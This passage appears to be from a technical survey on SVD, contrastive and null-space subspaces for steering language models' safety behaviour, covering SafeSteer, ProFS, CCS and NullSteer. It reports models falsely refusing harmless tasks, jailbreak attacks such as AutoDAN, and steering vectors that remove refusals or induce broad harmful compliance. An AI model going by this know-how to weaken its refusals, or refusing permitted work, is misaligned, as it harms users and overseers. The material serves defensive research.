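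The probe vectors can have an effective rank of one without being nearly identical in what they detect. Suppose each of the 55 vectors has a component of length 5 along a shared direction and a component of length 1 along a direction of its own, perpendicular to all the others. They then span 55 dimensions, but the first singular direction accounts for 96% of their squared length. The distinctions between kinds of harm lie almost entirely in the other 4%.

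The shared direction may also reflect the shared harmless prompts. If those ten prompts differ from the harmful ones in style, every probe can use that same difference. Average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on new data, which gives some reason for concern. The probes for weapons and data theft shared some of their highest-scoring words, including "spokesman" and "Halifax".

Shah and colleagues then projected each probe's direction out of the activations and trained new probes, which were still accurate. In Llorente-Saguer's corresponding test with max pooling, the average AUROC fell to 0.60, and almost to chance in two of the four models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means, which leaves linear detectors with little to use, whereas removing a probe's weight vector generally doesn't. The drop therefore doesn't show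 that the models represent harm in only one dimension.

The two interventions also had very different effects. Projecting out all 55 directions, or only the dominant one, raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 89% to 91%, a difference of two prompts. Subtracting the dominant direction from the activations at a chosen strength cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%.

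Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, show how much the count depends on the definition. They studied whether answers were correct, rather than harmful, and measured three kinds of dimension:

- The activations themselves varied locally in about 8 to 12 dimensions at the best layer.
- Detection worked best in a supervised subspace with 2 to 8 dimensions. Adding more made it worse, and GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.
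- To measure the causal dimension, they swapped part of the activation between correct and incorrect examples and checked whether the prediction flipped. This worked best with 1 to 5 dimensions.

The second count may overstate how many dimensions carry the signal, because a linear detector uses one direction and the extra dimensions can help it cancel noise, as in LOL.

### False refusals

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies cases where a model refuses a harmless task because the text it has to work on sounds dangerous. For instance, a model may refuse to classify the sentiment of a question about killing someone.

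They compared refused and answered prompts within each task, then measured how well a single direction could summarise the resulting set of directions. The table gives the share of each set that the best single direction captured.

| Model | Harmful requests | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Llama, false refusals clearly depended more on the task than correct refusals did. The gap was much smaller in the other two models, so the evidence that false refusals need a larger subspace comes mainly from Llama.

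The average directions for correct and false refusals also overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. Projecting the false-refusal direction onto the correct-refusal direction would therefore keep 45% of its squared length in Llama and 81% in Gemma. This means that projecting a steering vector onto the correct-refusal direction to clean it would not stop it from pushing the model towards false refusals.

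In one test on Llama, projecting the harmful-refusal direction out of the activations reduced false refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also reduced correct refusals from 65% to 20%. Steering adapted to each task eliminated the false refusals and left correct refusals at 30%. The main dataset contained only 48 false refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. A subspace with several dimensions could include directions for more tasks, but only if the prompts used to build it covered those tasks.

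## What happens when a steering vector is projected onto an SVD safety subspace?

SafeSteer, by Zeng and colleagues, is a defence for vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt together. Attackers can hide a harmful request in the image, for instance as a picture of the words, or add image noise that weakens the model's refusals. SafeSteer steers the model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights.

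### How SafeSteer works

Before deployment, Zeng and colleagues collect harmful and harmless inputs and record the activations at one layer twice for each input, with and without a safety prefix. The prefix is a piece of text such as "As an AI assistant, …". The difference between the two activations is the raw steering vector for that input. They stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix, apply SVD and keep the top D right singular vectors as the columns of B. When a new input arrives, SafeSteer does the following:

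1. It computes the raw steering vector v for this input, again by comparing activations with and without the prefix.
2. It splits v into the part inside the subspace, BBᵀv, and the remainder, v − BBᵀv.
3. It amplifies the first part and damps the other: v′ = γ₁BBᵀv + γ₂(v − BBᵀv), where γ₁ is above 1 and γ₂ is at least 0 but below 1.
4. A classifier, which is a small neural network that reads the last token's activations in the model's final layers, estimates the probability q that the input is harmful. This sets the strength, α = α₀(2q − 1).
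5. While the model writes the first tokens of its answer, SafeSteer replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + α‖h‖v′/‖v′‖.

If q is above one half, α is positive, and SafeSteer also applies the safety prefix to the answer. If q is below one half, α is negative. SafeSteer then leaves out the prefix and subtracts the vector, which is meant to make the answer more informative.

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5, the best settings were α₀ = 1, a layer near the 15th and the first 30 tokens. With α₀ = 1, an input classified as harmful with certainty gets a steering vector the same length as the activation. This is strong steering, because if the two vectors are at right angles, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original activation.

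Because the last step rescales v′, only the ratio of γ₁ to γ₂ matters. In the first section's example, v = (10, 5) has the projection (6, 8) and the remainder (4, −3). Setting γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 0.5 gives v′ = (14, 14.5) and raises the subspace's share of the squared length from 80% to 98%. Factors of 4 and 1 would give the same direction. SafeSteer projects only partially unless γ₂ is zero, although a large ratio comes close to a full projection.

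### What the subspace contains

The harm labels never enter the SVD, so swapping them would leave B unchanged. They matter only for training the classifier.

The rows are also not differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Each row compares an input with the same input plus a prefix, so it measures what the prefix does. If half of the inputs are harmful, the second-moment identity means that the SVD ranks directions by

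W + mmᵀ + ¼δδᵀ.

Here m is the prefix's average effect over all inputs, δ is the difference between its average effects on harmful and harmless inputs, and W is the covariance of its effects within each class. The shared effect m has a weight of 1, while δ has a weight of 1/4.

For example, suppose the prefix shifts every harmful input by (5, 1) and every harmless one by (5, −1). The second-moment matrix is diag(25, 1), so the first axis accounts for 96% of the squared length. Projecting onto that axis turns both shifts into (5, 0), which removes the difference between the prefix's effects on harmful and harmless inputs.

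SafeSteer may not need that part. If the prefix makes the model more cautious about everything, the shared effect could be a good steering vector, and the classifier can determine when to apply it. But m also includes effects of the prefix unrelated to caution, such as a change in tone. If the activations come from the last token, the versions with and without the prefix may end in different words, which would add a similar shift to every row. The SVD shows only that the prefix has its largest effects along the top directions, not that these directions are "most relevant to safe behavior", as Zeng and colleagues describe them.

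### How much does the subspace step add?

The main test used 40 questions about illegal activities from MM-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark for vision-language models. Zeng and colleagues tested each question once with a blank image and once with each of seven jailbreak methods, which gave 320 tests per model. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. SafeSteer lowered the average attack success rate from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA-v1.5, from 25.6% to 1.8% on MiniGPT-4 and from 24.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-VL. These were the lowest averages among the four defences tested on each model, although on Qwen2.5-VL only four fewer attacks succeeded against SafeSteer than against the next best defence.

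The paper measures utility with MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images. The score rose from 28.1 to 29.8 on LLaVA-v1.5 but fell slightly on the other two models, from 23.3 to 23.0 on one and from 52.6 to 52.5 on the other. The 1–2% improvement reported in the abstract therefore comes from one model.

To find out what each component contributes, they added them one at a time on LLaVA-v1.5.

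| Configuration | Successful attacks (of 320) | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 201 | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 68 | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Prefix only if the classifier flags the input | 68 | 21.2% | 27.8 |
| Raw steering vector added | 43 | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| Subspace step added | 35 | 10.9% | 29.7 |
| Strength adjusted to the classifier's score (full system) | 19 | 5.9% | 29.8 |

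The full system stops 182 attacks that succeed without a defence. The prefix accounts for 133 of these, raw steering for 25, adjusting the steering strength for 16 and the subspace step for 8.

Eight attacks could easily be chance. If we treat the two sets of 320 results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the success rates is

√(0.134 × 0.866/320 + 0.109 × 0.891/320) = 0.026.

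The observed difference is 0.025, or about one standard error. By the same calculation, the gain from raw steering is 2.6 standard errors and the gain from adjusting the strength is 2.3.

The samples aren't independent, because both configurations faced the same 320 attacks. A paired comparison would count only the attacks whose outcome changed. Suppose the subspace step stopped b attacks and let through c that had previously failed, so that b − c = 8. If the step had no real effect, the standard error of b − c would be about √(b + c). With b = 8 and c = 0, the difference is 2.8 standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence. With b = 43 and c = 35, which would mean no attack succeeded both times, the difference is only 0.9 standard errors. The totals in the table fit either case. The 320 tests also reuse 40 questions, and a model that answers a question under one attack is probably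 more likely to answer it under another, which makes the evidence weaker than 320 separate questions would provide.

The subspace step produced nearly all of the utility gain over the undefended model. But the full system subtracts the steering vector from inputs that the classifier labels harmless, which presumably include nearly all of MM-Vet. The score therefore mainly measures what happens when SafeSteer pushes the model away from the prefix's effect. It doesn't show whether projection makes the safety vector less damaging when SafeSteer adds it to a harmless input.

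SafeSteer would apply both the prefix and the steering vector to a harmless input if its classifier mistook the input for a harmful one. The classifier rarely made mistakes in Zeng and colleagues' tests, where its AUROC was at least 0.993 on every model. However, all the harmless inputs in those tests came from MM-Vet, and ordinary questions about pictures are easy to tell apart from jailbreaks. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would be harder to classify.

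### Would another subspace do as well?

Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions and found that five gave the lowest attack success rate and the highest utility. They conclude that the first few components capture the most important safety concepts and that later ones add noise.

SafeSteer's design could explain part of this pattern more simply. With zero dimensions, all of v lies outside the subspace, so the damping shrinks it evenly and the rescaling restores the raw vector (provided γ₂ isn't zero). With enough dimensions to contain v, the amplification stretches it evenly and the rescaling again restores the raw vector. The curve therefore starts and ends at the performance of raw steering. If any number of dimensions in between does better, even by chance, the best value will be an intermediate one.

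The experiments supporting the subspace step compare it with raw steering and with other numbers of SVD dimensions. They do not include a random, LDA or CCA subspace of the same size, so they can't show that the benefit comes from ranking directions by squared length.

A random subspace would be a weak baseline. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, five random directions contain on average 0.12% of a vector's squared length. If γ₁ is four times γ₂, amplifying that part turns the vector by only about 6 degrees, so the result would be almost the same as raw steering. A more informative baseline would use five random directions within the span of the raw steering vectors, or singular vectors 6 to 10, with γ₁ and γ₂ adjusted so that the vector turns by a similar angle. If these subspaces worked as well as the top five directions, the gain would not depend on the SVD's ranking.

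As another useful control, we could build a subspace from the effects of a similar-length prefix unrelated to safety and use it to filter the same raw safety vectors. If this lowered attack success as much, the original subspace would need no special connection to safety. It might help simply by making each input's noisy vector more like the average one. Mixing each raw vector with the average raw vector would test that explanation directly.

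Comparing SVD with an LDA or CCA subspace would show whether labels help. Zeng and colleagues have enough classes for five LDA dimensions, because their additional tests cover five kinds of harm (hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and pornography) and harmless inputs make a sixth class. If LDA on the labelled prefix effects did better than SVD, the SVD would be missing something specific to harm. If it did worse, the effect the prefix has on all inputs might be more useful for steering, or the covariance estimate might be poor. Testing the difference in means between harmful and harmless inputs as well would help separate those two explanations, since it doesn't require a covariance estimate.

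### Removing a toxic subspace instead

ProFS uses SVD to find a subspace to remove rather than one to keep. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, developed it to make models write less toxic text, such as insults and obscenities. Their data are pairs of texts with the same opening words, one taken from Wikipedia and the other continued in a toxic way. At each layer they want to edit, they proceed as follows:

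1. Record one activation vector per text and subtract the non-toxic vector from the toxic one in each pair.
2. Average the non-toxic activations to get a vector μ, and project its direction out of every difference.
3. Apply SVD to the resulting matrix and keep the top k directions as the columns of B.
4. Replace the MLP's output matrix M with (I − BBᵀ)M.

After the edit, the MLP can no longer write to the residual stream along the chosen directions, but attention still can. The edit is permanent, so the model needs no steering when it runs.

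Uppaal and colleagues call step 2 centring, but it keeps the average toxic shift, apart from any part along μ. Centring in PCA would remove that average. To interpret μ, the researchers looked for the tokens whose output vectors match it best, and found very common ones such as the comma, "and" and "the".

The table shows the results for GPT-2 medium. Toxicity is scored on the model's continuations of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

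| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| ProFS | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without removing μ | 9.9% | 94.9 |
| ProFS with half of the labels swapped | 28.2% | 32.0 |

Without step 2, toxicity fell much further, which would look like an improvement if toxicity were the only measure, but the model began to produce nonsense. For example, it continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and a made-up Latin name. The SVD had evidently picked up a direction necessary for ordinary language, which the edit then removed.

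Even with step 2, some of the leading directions were not about toxicity. The tokens that best matched the top two singular vectors were mostly swear words, but the third vector matched words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth matched words such as "nation" and "globalization". Uppaal and colleagues removed only the top two directions in GPT-2 medium.

The researchers first estimated k, the number of directions in the subspace, with ScreeNot, a statistical tool that uses the singular values. They note, however, that ScreeNot optimises a different objective from finding the toxic subspace. They then chose k by cross-validation and used ten directions for the larger models. They warn that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the choice of singular vectors, and that a poor choice can badly damage a model's abilities.

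### What the pairs contribute

Swapping half of the labels had little effect because a swap turns the difference dᵢ into −dᵢ, and both contribute the same term, dᵢdᵢᵀ, to the second-moment matrix. The small remaining change could come from μ, which now averages a mixture of toxic and non-toxic texts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on preferred and rejected texts, was much less robust. With half of the labels swapped, it left GPT-2 medium at 51.4% toxicity, higher than the unedited model.

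Uppaal and colleagues present this robustness as an advantage, and it is one for noisy data, since randomly swapping half of the signs would bring the difference in means close to zero. But the experiment also confirms that the SVD doesn't identify which member of a pair is toxic. ProFS works without this information because projecting out a direction removes the signal whatever its sign. Steering requires choosing which way to push, and SafeSteer gets this from each input's raw vector and from the classifier.

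The pairs themselves still provide supervision, because someone has to choose texts that differ in toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this can be enough. In slightly different notation, they write the activations of a toxic text and its non-toxic partner as

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Tf + Cg + u⁺
x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻.

The columns of T are toxic directions, and those of C are directions for context, such as topic. The coefficients a⁺, a⁻, f and g vary between pairs, and u⁺ and u⁻ are noise. Subtracting within each pair cancels the context, and projecting out μ removes the common-token direction, leaving only the toxic part and the noise. If the noise is small compared with the weakest toxic direction, the top k singular vectors nearly span the toxic subspace, except for any part of it along μ.

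Under these assumptions, the best subspace for reconstruction also isolates toxicity. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that both texts have the same context component Cg. The actual pairs share an opening but often differ widely in content after it, which may be why topic words appeared among the leading singular vectors. SafeSteer's pairs match more closely because both members contain the same image and question, but they differ in the prefix rather than in harmfulness.

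ProFS lowered toxicity in all five models that Uppaal and colleagues tested. The reduction was large in GPT-2 medium and Mistral 7B (from 42.5% to 30.4%) but small in OPT 6.7B (from 46.5% to 43.5%). On average, the scores of the four larger models on seven general tasks changed by less than one percentage point. Toxic language is a relatively favourable case for such pairs because it often depends on particular words, whereas two requests can use nearly the same words and differ only in whether the answer would be dangerous.

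### An SVD of gradients

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that directions computed from activation differences may predict toxicity without causing it. They apply the SVD to gradients instead.

The method first has the model write toxic text. It then masks or removes one token at a time and labels a token toxic if the text becomes sufficiently less toxic without it. For each toxic token, it computes the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the final-layer activation and scales that gradient to length one. An SVD of these gradients gives the subspace, and during generation the method projects some or all of this subspace out of the final-layer activations. This lowered Mistral 7B's toxicity by 38% relative to the unmodified model. Combining the method with existing ones, including ProFS, reduced toxicity further.

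The Eckart–Young theorem gives the same guarantee as before, but for a matrix that describes effects on the output. A direction ranks highly if small movements along it change the probabilities of many toxic tokens, even if the activations vary little along it.

The use of the final layer limits what these gradients can capture. If uⱼ is the output vector of token j and pⱼ its predicted probability, the gradient for a toxic token y is

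u_y − Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ,

where Σⱼ is a sum over the vocabulary. This is the toxic token's output vector minus the average output vector of the tokens the model expected. The subspace therefore consists largely of directions that make toxic words more or less likely. That suits the task of reducing swearing, but dangerous instructions can be perfectly polite.

### Changing the rank of harmful steering vectors

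Two 2026 studies varied the number of SVD directions in vectors that make a model behave worse. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed the activation differences between a model and a copy fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Steering the original model with the average difference made it comply with harmful requests in many unrelated areas. A vector built from a single SVD direction did not have this effect. Adding more directions strengthened the effect until it levelled off at around ten.

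Cao and colleagues conclude that the harmful signal lies mostly in a low-dimensional subspace, but their low-rank vectors are not projections of the average difference. They centre the differences before the SVD, which removes the average shift. They then add up the top k directions, weighting each by its share of the variance, and rescale the sum to the length of the average difference. Later directions get small weights, so the sum changes little as k increases. The steering effect could therefore level off even if the harmful signal extended over many more dimensions. The average difference had a much stronger effect than any of the low-rank vectors, which suggests that they left out a good part of what produces the effect.

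In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) wanted to simulate assistants that respond badly to people in a mental-health crisis, in order to develop protective instructions. Steering with vectors for several harmful traits at once made the text incoherent, so they projected each vector onto an SVD subspace of the model's activations on a mixture of general and trait-related prompts.

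Projecting onto the smallest subspaces kept the text coherent but removed most of the harmful behaviour. Larger subspaces restored the behaviour but made the text somewhat less coherent. This fits the finding that harm lies mostly outside the direction along which ordinary activations vary most. However, projection also shortens a vector, and Chia and colleagues didn't rescale the result, so some of the loss at low rank may be due to weaker steering.

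With a suitable rank and strength, the projected vectors produced much of the harmful behaviour while the text stayed largely coherent. Projection onto an SVD subspace can therefore help preserve a model's general ability, which was SafeSteer's aim. But these vectors still made the model more harmful, so this kind of projection does not by itself filter out harm.

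## Do subspaces built against benign data work better?

An SVD ranks directions by how much of one dataset lies along them, but ordinary data may lie along the same directions just as much. Some steering methods therefore compare the first dataset with a second, often made up of harmless ("benign") prompts, and look for directions that matter in the first but not the second.

### Contrastive PCA

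Abid and colleagues introduced contrastive PCA in 2018. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Discriminative Analytics of Multiple Datasets* (Chen, Wang and Giannakis, 2018) explains its purpose with an example from cancer research. Suppose we have gene-expression measurements from cancer patients and want to find subtypes of the disease. PCA of these measurements is likely to find demographic differences instead. Healthy people differ in the same ways, so we can use their measurements to identify which directions to avoid.

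Let Cₜ be the covariance of the target data (the patients) and C_b the covariance of the background data (the healthy people), after centring each dataset on its own mean. The table shows what each of four methods maximises over directions u. As before, δ is the difference in means and W is the average within-class covariance.

| Method | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|
| PCA of the target data | uᵀCₜu |
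| Contrastive PCA | uᵀCₜu − c · uᵀC_b u |
| Discriminative PCA | uᵀCₜu / uᵀC_b u |
| LDA | (uᵀδ)² / uᵀWu |

The number c sets the penalty for background variance. Discriminative PCA, Chen and colleagues' method, doesn't need this number because it takes a ratio. Despite its name, it ignores the gap between the class means, as does contrastive PCA.

The four methods can disagree completely. Suppose the data have four uncorrelated axes:

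| Axis | Target variance | Background variance | Gap between means | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 0 | PCA |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 | Contrastive PCA with c = 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | Discriminative PCA |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | LDA |

Axis 1 has the most variance, but the background data varies nearly as much along it. The difference between the two datasets' variances is largest on axis 2, at 10, while their ratio is largest on axis 3, at 20. Only LDA finds axis 4, where the datasets have equal variance but different means.

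Chen and colleagues note that no rule of thumb exists for choosing c. With c = 0, contrastive PCA is ordinary PCA. The method agrees with discriminative PCA when c equals the highest achievable ratio, which is 20 in the example. When c is very large, the target variance hardly matters, and the method returns the directions along which the background varies least.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

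Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, adapt this idea to steering vectors. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), needs activations for several classes, such as texts that express different emotions. To steer towards one of them, say anger, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean activation of each class, average these means to get the grand mean, and subtract the grand mean from every activation.
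2. For each class j, compute the scatter Sⱼ = Σⱼ + δⱼδⱼᵀ, where Σⱼ is the covariance within the class and δⱼ is the distance and direction from the grand mean to the class mean.
3. Take the target's scatter and subtract c times the average scatter of the other classes: A = Sₜ − c · S̄.
4. Make the top k eigenvectors of A the columns of B.
5. Project the target's shift onto their span. The steering vector is BBᵀδₜ.

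Unlike contrastive PCA, CCS includes the class means in the scatter, so a direction can rank highly because the target's mean is unusual there. But this doesn't work well with only two classes. The grand mean is then halfway between them, so the class means are at ½δ and −½δ, and both scatters contain the same term, ¼δδᵀ. Subtracting gives

A = Σₜ − cΣ_b + (1 − c) · ¼δδᵀ,

where Σ_b is the covariance of the other class. At c = 1 the mean shift cancels completely, and above 1 it counts against a direction.

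Adding more comparison classes solves this problem. If there are K classes and all except the target have the same mean, that shared mean is 1/(K − 1) as far from the grand mean as the target's mean is. The shift then enters A with a weight of 1 − c/(K − 1)², which is 0.99 with ten comparison classes and c = 1.

In the four-axis example with two classes and c = 1, axes 1 to 4 score 5, 10, 0.95 and 0. A two-dimensional subspace therefore consists of axes 1 and 2, and the projected steering vector is zero because the whole mean shift lies along axis 4. If we replace the background with ten classes, each with the background's mean and covariance, axis 4 scores 7.4. The subspace then consists of axes 2 and 4, so the projection keeps the whole shift. A designer who has only harmful and harmless prompts should therefore divide the harmless ones into several classes or keep c below 1.

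Xenos and colleagues found that adding five to ten comparison concepts to a single neutral class clearly improved steering. Performance peaked at 20 and declined at 50. The cancellation may explain part of the early gain, although more classes also change the grand mean.

### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested whether CCS removes unwanted signals by planting one. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which steering should make a model include a concept, such as islands or dog training, in its answers to unrelated instructions. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency.

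They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics. In the other, about 90% of the examples came from one topic, so a steering vector computed from them could easily pick up that topic along with the concept.

Without projection, the vector's score fell from 0.565 on the balanced data to 0.306 on the skewed data. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. CCS scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of its balanced score, and its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction. Using the topic labels to remove the topic direction exactly raised the skewed-data score from 0.306 to 0.583. CCS achieved most of that gain without topic labels.

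CCS can detect a nuisance of this kind because the comparison classes also vary along it, so it would miss a nuisance that occurs only in the target class. If every harmful prompt ended in a full stop and no comparison prompt did, the comparison classes would scatter little along the full-stop direction, while the harmful class would be far from the grand mean. CCS would then keep the punctuation as part of the harm signal. Removing it would require comparison prompts both with and without a final full stop.

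### The main comparison

Xenos and colleagues tested CCS on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in four domains: AxBench, personality traits, emotions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. CCS beat every other steering method tested in all 12 combinations of model and domain. They did not measure refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, and the domain closest to safety was TruthfulQA.

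The table shows the average improvement over the unsteered model's score in three of the domains. The personality figures are small partly because unsteered models already scored above 60 out of 100.

| Method | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | +143% | +18% | +236% |
| First singular vector | +119% | +11% | +229% |
| PCA | +193% | +20% | +249% |
| Linear-AcT | +198% | +24% | +161% |
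| CCS | +404% | +29% | +321% |

Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each coordinate, instead of adding a fixed vector, so that activations of one class are distributed like those of the other.

The first singular vector comes from an SVD of the target activations after subtracting the comparison class's mean. By the second-moment identity, this SVD ranks directions by Σₜ + δδᵀ, which includes the mean shift δ. Even so, the first singular vector did slightly worse than δ itself.

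The PCA baseline uses up to 32 principal components of the target class, centred on the class's own mean. Since the experiment adds a single vector, the method presumably projects the mean shift onto these components, much as an SVD defence would. On average, PCA beat the unprojected difference in means in all three domains, so a subspace chosen by variance alone can improve a steering vector. On Gemma, however, PCA did worse for personality (72.7 against 77.2) and emotion (77.5 against 78.9).

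PCA also had a tuning advantage, because the researchers chose its number of components for each concept, while the difference in means had no such setting. They also used the final scores to choose the steering strength for each concept. They note that, for emotion, this helped PCA more than it helped the difference in means. When all emotions shared one strength, PCA scored well below the difference in means.

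Tuning CCS's two settings, k and c, can't explain most of its lead, because it still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations with k fixed at 32 and c at 1. Projection also raised the AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points when Xenos and colleagues applied it to the plain difference in means.

The contribution of the contrast itself is less clear. Tuning selected c = 0 for 7 of the 36 combinations of model and emotion or personality trait. This setting removes the comparison classes' scatter from A, leaving an ordinary SVD of the target activations measured from the grand mean.

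On TruthfulQA, tuning selected c = 1 in five of six cases. If truthful and untruthful sentences were the only two classes, the mean shift cancelled out of A, and the subspace depended only on how the two classes differed in scatter. CCS still scored 92.2 on Gemma, compared with 84.8 for the difference in means. But the score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, and an unsteered model sometimes avoids a falsehood by declining to comment, so some of the gain may come from answering more often.

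The gain from CCS depends on how much text quality a user requires. For personality and emotion, the researchers counted only steering strengths at which fluency and relevance were both at least 85 out of 100. When they raised this threshold to 90, the personality gain from CCS fell from 29% to 17%, below Linear-AcT's 25% (though the 25% leaves out one trait on Gemma that never met the threshold). On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than CCS.

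### Spectral editing of activations

Spectral editing of activations (SEA) (Qiu et al., 2024) is the steering method closest to canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Xenos et al. describe SEA as computing cross-covariances from positive and negative examples, then keeping directions aligned with the target class and discarding those aligned with the other class.

Unlike CCA, an SVD of an unwhitened cross-covariance (partial least squares) favours directions with high variance. Suppose we record activations for two versions of the same questions, and both sets share a topic component with variance 100 and a truthfulness component with variance 1. If both components match perfectly between the versions, their cross-covariances are 100 and 1, so the SVD ranks topic first. CCA would give both a correlation of 1. Neither method identifies which component is about truth, so that information has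 to come from SEA's comparison with negative examples.

SEA had the weakest results in Xenos and colleagues' tests. It improved scores by 35% on AxBench, 1% for personality and 6% for emotion, and raised Gemma's TruthfulQA score only from 79.5 to 79.7. These results don't show that cross-covariances identify the wrong directions, because SEA and CCS also edit activations differently. SEA replaces an activation with its projection, or with a mixture of the two, whereas CCS adds a vector that can be as long as the activation. In several of the published examples, SEA's text was identical to the unsteered model's. Using SEA's directions to filter the same mean shift that CCS filters would be a fairer test of the subspace.

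### Steering in the null space of harmless activations

Contrastive PCA with a very large c returns the directions along which the background varies least. Null-space methods use such directions to decide which prompts to steer. Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a language model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) addresses this with a null-space method that learns a shift close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal direction for harmful ones.

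NullSteer, which Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, extends the approach to models that take images. Both methods replace an activation h with

h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ is the steering strength and Δ is a square matrix. To leave harmless prompts alone, Δ has to satisfy

ΔH_b = 0,

where the columns of H_b are activations from harmless prompts. Every row of Δ must then be perpendicular to all of these activations. The vectors with this property form the null space of H_b (strictly, its left null space). If P is the projection onto it, any matrix of the form Δ = MP meets the constraint.

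Zhu and colleagues find P using the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalues at or near zero. These are the smallest singular directions of the harmless activations, which a truncated SVD of the same activations would discard. SafeSteer instead amplifies the largest singular directions, but of a matrix that contains the effects of a safety prefix rather than harmless activations.

A regression on harmful prompts then determines M. It minimises

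‖MPH_m − R‖² + γ‖MP‖²,

where the columns of H_m are harmful activations, the columns of R are the shifts we want for them, and γ limits the size of the map.

If every harmful prompt should receive the same refusal vector r, so that each column of R is r, the solution has a simple form:

Δh = r · wᵀPh, with w ∝ (W_P + (γ/n)I)⁻¹μ_P.

Here μ_P and W_P are the mean and covariance of the n harmful activations after projection. The map multiplies the refusal vector by a score for the prompt, wᵀPh. Because the projected harmless activations are all zero, μ_P is the difference between the harmful and harmless means inside the null space, and w is an LDA direction with shrinkage.

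P therefore restricts only what the method measures. The refusal vector r is not projected, so it can point in directions that are prominent in harmless activations. The method uses the null space as a detector to decide how much to steer, whereas SafeSteer and CCS filter the steering vector itself. Adjusting the amount also addresses the problem that a fixed vector moves harmful and harmless activations equally.

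For example, let the harmless activations be (5, 0) and (−5, 0) and the harmful ones (4, 2) and (−4, 2). The null space is the second axis. With γ = 0, the regression scores each activation as half its second coordinate, so both harmful prompts receive exactly r and both harmless ones receive nothing.

### When there is no exact null space

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has an exact null space only if the harmless activations span fewer than 4,096 dimensions. With more than 4,096 prompts, real activations will usually span the whole space, because each has some small component of its own. Only the zero vector is then perpendicular to all of them, so the exact constraint forces Δ to be zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend their calculation for cases with many more harmless samples than dimensions, so in practice the method relies on near-zero eigenvalues.

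Using fewer prompts doesn't really solve the problem. With 200 harmless prompts, the null space has at least 3,896 dimensions and the constraint holds exactly for those 200, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other prompts. A new harmless prompt will probably have a component in the null space, so the method may steer it.

We can calculate the cost of keeping directions that are only nearly null. Let uⱼ be the eigenvectors that P keeps and λⱼ the average squared component of the harmless activations along each. The average squared shift that harmless prompts receive, before multiplying by the squared steering strength, is

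‖r‖² · Σⱼ λⱼ(wᵀuⱼ)²,

where Σⱼ is a sum over the kept directions. Small λⱼ help, but w matters too. Suppose P keeps one direction with λ = 0.01, and every harmful prompt has a component of 1 along it. A weight of 1 then gives harmful prompts the full refusal vector, and harmless ones a typical shift of 10% of its length. If the harmful component is only 0.2, the weight has to be 5, and the typical shift on harmless prompts rises to 50%.

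A near-zero eigenvalue is therefore safe only if harmful prompts activate that direction much more than harmless ones do. Keeping only directions with very small λⱼ may discard most of the harmful signal, while a looser cut-off recovers more of it but also lets through more of the harmless activations. The earlier finding that harm lies almost at right angles to the main direction of harmless variation is encouraging, but it covers only one component, and null-space methods may remove hundreds or thousands.

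This can fail in the example that showed the limits of the Eckart–Young theorem, where the harmful activations were (6, 1) and (−6, 1) and the harmless ones were (6, −1) and (−6, −1). The harmless activations have no exact null space, but the second axis contains less than 3% of their squared length, so it looks nearly null. If we keep that axis, harmful prompts score 1 and harmless ones score −1. The method then shifts harmless prompts as far as harmful ones, but away from refusal.

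Here we could fix the problem by subtracting the harmless mean, (0, −1), from every activation before applying the map. The harmless activations become (6, 0) and (−6, 0), so the second axis is an exact null space, and the harmful prompts stand out along it.

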